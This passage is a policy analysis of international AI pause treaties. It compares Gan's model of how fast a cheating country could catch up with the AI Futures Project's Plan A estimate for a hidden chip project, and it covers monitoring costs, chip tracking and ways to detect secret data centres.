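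Governments could trade one limit against another, as negotiators with Iran did with centrifuges and uranium. Allowing a stronger model under a given cap on chips might result in the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model under twice that cap. The limits would also change with events. The authority could order the deletion of the best permitted model if someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, or lower the cap on chips if someone released a powerful model.

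This has an advantage over a fixed compute threshold because it ties the limits to the time other governments would have to respond. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the 25 kg of uranium-235 that let both sides calculate the Iran target. The proposal's two dangerous capabilities might arrive years apart, and governments might disagree about whether a model had either.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures in reply, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with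 the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities. Developers can check whether a model is within a loss limit, but they can't tell from its loss how far it is from a dangerous capability.

The calculation is harder still because AI can speed up its own development. Suppose the remaining research would take three years at today's pace, but AI doubles the pace every year. After t years, researchers have done (2^t − 1) / ln 2 years' worth of work at the original pace, so they finish in about 19 months. If the pace doubles every six months, they need 14 months. The three-year target leaves enough margin in both cases. With a two-year target, the faster case would take only eleven and a half months, just short of the writer's minimum.

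Nobody has published the rate this formula needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question unusually closely, and METR was an independent evaluator with extensive access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them. A treaty authority would need better evidence, and companies would have the same reason to withhold it.

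Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how far governments can move back the starting point for rebuilding. Governments can delete closed models if they find every copy, which would also stop competitors from training cheaply on those models' answers, but they cannot recall open weights that people have already saved. The writer acknowledges this and puts the best open models six to eight months behind the closed frontier. By those figures, deleting every closed model would lengthen a breakout time of one to two years to between 18 and 32 months. The lower end would be six months short of the two-year minimum, and governments would have to make up the difference by cutting the number of chips.

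## Models of secret AI advances and the time left to respond

A minimum breakout time protects other governments only if they notice the violation before it succeeds. Two estimates from 2026 differ greatly on how much time they might have. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates that a country secretly breaking a pause in AI development could catch up with the leader in 12 months when the pause begins, and in less than six months once it has lasted two years. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks a hidden project would probably need more than a decade.

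### Own research and learning from the leader

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. It measures AI capability on a scale from zero to one. At zero, AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models, and at one it surpasses human scientists in every field ("top-expert AI" below). At full speed, the leader goes from zero to one in 18 months. The first half takes about 15 of those months, because research speeds up as models improve and compute grows.

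The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Suppose the leader halts. Let G be the capability gap at that moment, a the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month through diffusion. If a stays constant, the catch-up time T* is

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

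where ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio δG/a compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

If diffusion starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research and δ is 13.3 percent a month, T* is 12 months. The follower slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to learn from the leader. It covers 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six, and by the end it is moving at a fifth of its initial speed. If it kept up its initial speed, it would close the whole gap in six months.

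Nobody has measured these rates. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the raw lead would be four to eight months and the catch-up time about a year. With a six-month lead, the simple formula implies that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

### Why a pause shortens the catch-up time

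Suppose both countries agree to stop capability research while continuing safety research and installing more chips. The gap between them stays the same. But if the follower starts cheating after a year, it has more chips than it had at the beginning, and its research goes faster.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed (a) rises with the square root of compute, and therefore doubles every year. In the simple formula, T* then falls from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up the follower's research along the way, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. The nuclear equivalent would be a state that froze its uranium stock but kept adding centrifuges.

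Inspection standards would therefore have to tighten during a pause. Gan gives the example of a rule requiring inspectors to detect a violation within a year, which is just adequate at the start of the pause. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

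The catch-up time shrinks in the model only because compute grows. If a treaty also froze the number and quality of chips, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. It would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure includes the effect of chips the follower adds while catching up. Gan does not explore a complete freeze, but finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the initial catch-up time to 13.3 months. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, raises it to 14.9 months.

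Governments would have a strong reason to want a long pause despite the shrinking window. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A 12-month mutual pause lowers that to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI can end the danger from both programmes. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

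### When monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth

Gan uses "response window" to mean the catch-up time minus the time the other country needs to restart its own programme. The window starts when the cheating starts, so it includes the time before anyone detects the cheating.

To find out how long a window an agreement needs, Gan scores each outcome for each government. A mutual pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2 to the government that makes it. A government that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If it discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and both governments get 1.0, as in an open race.

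If a cheat is caught in time with probability p, its expected payoff is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). This equals 2.5, the payoff from complying, when p is 32 percent, so monitoring must give at least a 32 percent chance of detection within the window to deter cheating.

If inspectors would discover a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires proportionally more monitoring. Monitoring also costs each government 27m on the same scale as the scores. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither government will pay for more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate the window must last at least

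0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. By month 24, the cost would leave each government with a payoff of 0.699, less than it would get from racing.

Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because each government would still race if it expected the other to. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Keeping that chance below 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either government is willing to pay for.

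| Change to Gan's baseline | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has equal compute, is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader | Never |
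| Equal compute and capability; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring lets governments afford more of it and so accept a shorter window. Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. Shared safety research also shortens it, by making the pause more attractive. Gan estimates that if the follower matched the leader's safety work, the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Applying the same cut to the risk assumed in the scores raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

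Equal compute has the opposite effect, because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. An agreement between two such countries could begin only if monitoring became much cheaper. At half the baseline cost, 4.4 months would be enough for an agreement to begin.

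The time needed to restart deserves more attention because the model's baseline sets it at zero. If a government needed more than about five months to check the evidence, make a decision and get its programme running again, cooperation would not be worthwhile even at the start. Governments took more than four years to impose UN sanctions on Iran after its secret enrichment programme came to light.

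### What counts as a decisive lead

The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan chose the scores, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute, and took the lead and the initial catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. No evidence guides the values that the scores assign to survival and strategic control, but these values strongly affect the result. If the leader gets 55 percent of control after a race instead of 50 percent, cheating becomes more tempting for the follower and the final date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

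The risks in the scores are also milder than those in the rest of the scenario. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race looks so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so monitoring cannot deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The finding that catch-up time shrinks as compute grows is much more robust than any of these dates.

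In the baseline, the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower overtakes the frozen leader after a year, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace.

If a country wins by reaching top-expert AI first, the follower gains nothing by cheating in this scenario. Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack or make threats before either side finishes. Schelling and Bollfrass similarly disagreed about whether a few nuclear weapons would be worth having before a rival had rebuilt its own.

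### Plan A's hidden project

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 on behalf of the AI Futures Project, sets out a scenario called Plan A. It describes what they think governments should do rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of chips and let each other audit their data centres. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement collapsed.

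In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, summarises how inspectors would find chips. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace most other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If one country secretly used the remaining 1.5 percent to train the most dangerous AI it could, that country would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

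One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project said it assumes the project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world would have the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half used for AI research and development. A reader calculated from the branch that the secret project would reach top-expert AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The pause begins in 2030, when unrestricted development would have been about a year from superintelligence, so the reader asked why the secret project takes "10+ years to do 1 year of work".

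The project answered that compute drives most progress, and 500,000 chips are very few compared with 100 million. As a rough check, Gan's square-root rule implies that research with 200 times less compute would be about 14 times slower, so a year's work begun in 2030 would end in 2044. But the result depends heavily on what the hidden project's compute is compared with. A modeller writing in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* put it at about 30 times less than the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the same rule, a year's work would then take about five and a half years.

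The share of missing chips is also uncertain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), factories have made 20.2 million chips, and investigators can identify the owner of 15.7 million. They could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share that Plan A expects to miss. The missing chips might belong to many different owners, so a million is an upper limit on the size of one hidden project. If a single government had them all, its research would be 40 percent faster than with 500,000, according to the square-root rule.

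### A more efficient algorithm

The decade also depends on algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and a hidden project could read about every improvement. The AI Futures Project tries to limit this advantage by having legal projects improve mainly through more compute, which a hidden project cannot copy, and by having regulators hold back research on better algorithms. Romeo Dean, who helped design the scenario, conceded in a podcast that slowing this research would depend mostly on regulation, since publication alone would not discourage enough of it.

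One reader of the scenario, citing the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that limits on data centres would achieve little because researchers who can communicate freely will probably discover and publish an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader would instead restrict the sharing of AI research, much as the United States restricts information about nuclear weapons.

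A large enough improvement in algorithms would invalidate the estimate. An algorithm that needed 1/200 as much compute would let 500,000 chips do the work of 100 million. If efficiency kept tripling each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed from past trends, it would improve by that much in slightly under five years. Legal projects would also know about the improvement, but the treaty would prevent them from using it to exceed the permitted level of capability, so only a project that broke the treaty would benefit fully.

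The modellers replied that very large jumps in efficiency are rare, especially ones that work with far less compute than the leading laboratories use. People have long tried and failed to build AI that works more like a brain. The modellers would worry more if someone could explain why Plan A would increase the effort going into such discoveries. Their argument is reasonable for any single year, but a decade-long treaty allows many more chances for a surprise.

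Another participant doubted that keeping a highly efficient algorithm secret would solve the problem. If the American and Chinese governments both learned of it, each could run it without the other knowing. Keeping it from everyone else would reduce the number of potential cheaters, but the two most capable would remain.

Aging hardware might slow a hidden AI project. One critic believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project lasting more than a decade would have to replace all its chips at least once, and each purchase would give inspectors another chance to find the project.

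### Why one estimate is in months and the other in years

Gan's follower does research at 13 percent of the leader's pace. Under the square-root rule, a country could reach that pace with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That is close to the 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss, although the two percentages are shares of different totals. The difference between a year and a decade must therefore come mainly from assumptions other than the follower's research pace.

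The table below shows how much each of those assumptions matters by changing them one at a time in Gan's equations. The first row is Gan's own result, and the other rows use the same starting gap and initial research speed.

| Learns from the leader? | Compute | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doubles every six months | The leader's frozen level | 12 months |
| No | Doubles every six months | The leader's frozen level | 20 months |
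| No | Fixed | The leader's frozen level | 39 months |
| No | Fixed | Top-expert AI | 23 years |

The end point makes the largest difference. Gan's model counts the time until the follower catches up with a leader that starts six months ahead and stays at the bottom of the capability scale. In Plan A, the hidden project has to advance from AI at about the 2030 level to superintelligence. It also has a roughly fixed stock of chips, while Gan's follower can use a growing national supply.

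The Plan A estimate allows for the hidden project learning something, so the last row understates the project's prospects. The comparison also leaves out differences between the two models of progress. Still, it shows that both estimates could be right, just as estimates that Japan is a few weeks or several years from a nuclear weapon could both be right if they use different end points.

The two cases correspond roughly to breakout and sneak-out. Gan's follower secretly restarts its whole national programme, which is like a state diverting a declared enrichment plant to make weapons-grade uranium. The follower moves quickly, but inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if they were already auditing its data centres. Plan A's hidden project is a sneak-out with undeclared chips. It is harder to find but has to stay hidden for years.

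If one country instead broke out openly by expelling the auditors from its data centres, others would know at once and would have almost the entire catch-up time to respond. The modellers in the Plan A discussion seem more worried about the agreement breaking down than about secret projects. They put the chance of a secret project reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance of the deal dissolving or badly weakening by then at around 50 percent.

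Gan's results are a more serious warning about that danger. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, more than three times as long as cooperation remains worthwhile in Gan's baseline. If compute doubled every six months for five years, it would grow a thousandfold, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of less than a month. The comparison is loose because Plan A would pause at top-expert AI rather than at the bottom of Gan's scale. But the AI Futures Project plans to expand compute greatly, so any country that broke the agreement would have far more of it.

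The value of a hidden project also depends on what everyone else has. A critic suggested dismantling the chip industry, so that a treaty would take 10 to 20 years to undo if it failed. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of powerful legal AI, but might give a decisive one in a world that had given up AI. A secret nuclear arsenal is likewise worth more when other states have no nuclear weapons than when they have hundreds.

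### How quickly others might notice

As with a secret nuclear programme, a longer project gives inspectors more chances to find it. If they have a 2 percent chance each month, their chance of finding it is 22 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten years. Weak monitoring could therefore be adequate against Plan A's longer hidden project but nearly useless against Gan's follower.

Researchers have proposed many ways to find hidden data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, with methods that include inspections, satellite and infrared images, public records, and documents from companies that supply data centres. Suppliers' documents could be useful because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. But a site would be hard to find with these methods if it was underwater, or otherwise well hidden and run with tight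 security.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies, whistleblowers, interviews and analysis of electricity grids. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate. A country might avoid the grid by using a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. Power use will also become a weaker clue, because the amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, new chips with the same total capacity would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, though chips hidden at the start would still draw as much as before.

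A training project needs researchers as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research, including some aimed at secret projects. These checks could matter most if algorithms became efficient enough to run on a few thousand chips, since people might then be easier to find than hardware.

None of these proposals includes a measured detection time. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal, but could not completely rule out a hidden one. It also notes that public information reveals little about what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their methods.

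The AI Futures Project is confident that by 2040 both governments would know that no secret project existed. That confidence depends partly on reliable lie detectors, which one member of the project thought about two-thirds likely to exist in the scenario. Without them the project is less sure, but it still thinks inspectors would very probably find a site with 500,000 chips.

### Data that would improve the estimates

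Gan's initial catch-up time depends mostly on diffusion, which researchers could measure directly by recording how long other developers take to match each new capability. They could then compare cases in which the leader published its methods with cases in which it kept them secret. If secrecy made little difference, the follower's own research would matter more than Gan assumes, and catch-up times would be shorter.

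The effect of compute on research speed is just as important for Plan A. Doubling the hidden project's chips makes its research 40 percent faster under the square-root rule, but twice as fast if research speed is proportional to compute. AI companies could test which relationship holds by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute. They could also publish how much less compute each new method needs, which would show how often large jumps in efficiency occur and whether the methods behind them work at small scale.

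Governments could estimate detection times with exercises in which one team secretly sets up a cluster of known size and inspectors try to find it. Repeating this with clusters of different sizes would give a rate to use for m in Gan's model, though a friendly exercise might not match the secrecy of a real project. An audited count of chips, including how many fail each year, would narrow the gap between the 1.5 percent and 5 percent estimates of missing hardware.

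The time needed to respond is the easiest quantity to test, because testing it requires no access to a rival's laboratories. An exercise could give officials realistic but ambiguous evidence of cheating and have them decide whether to restart their own programme. If they regularly took more than five months, Gan's baseline agreement would fail on its first day.
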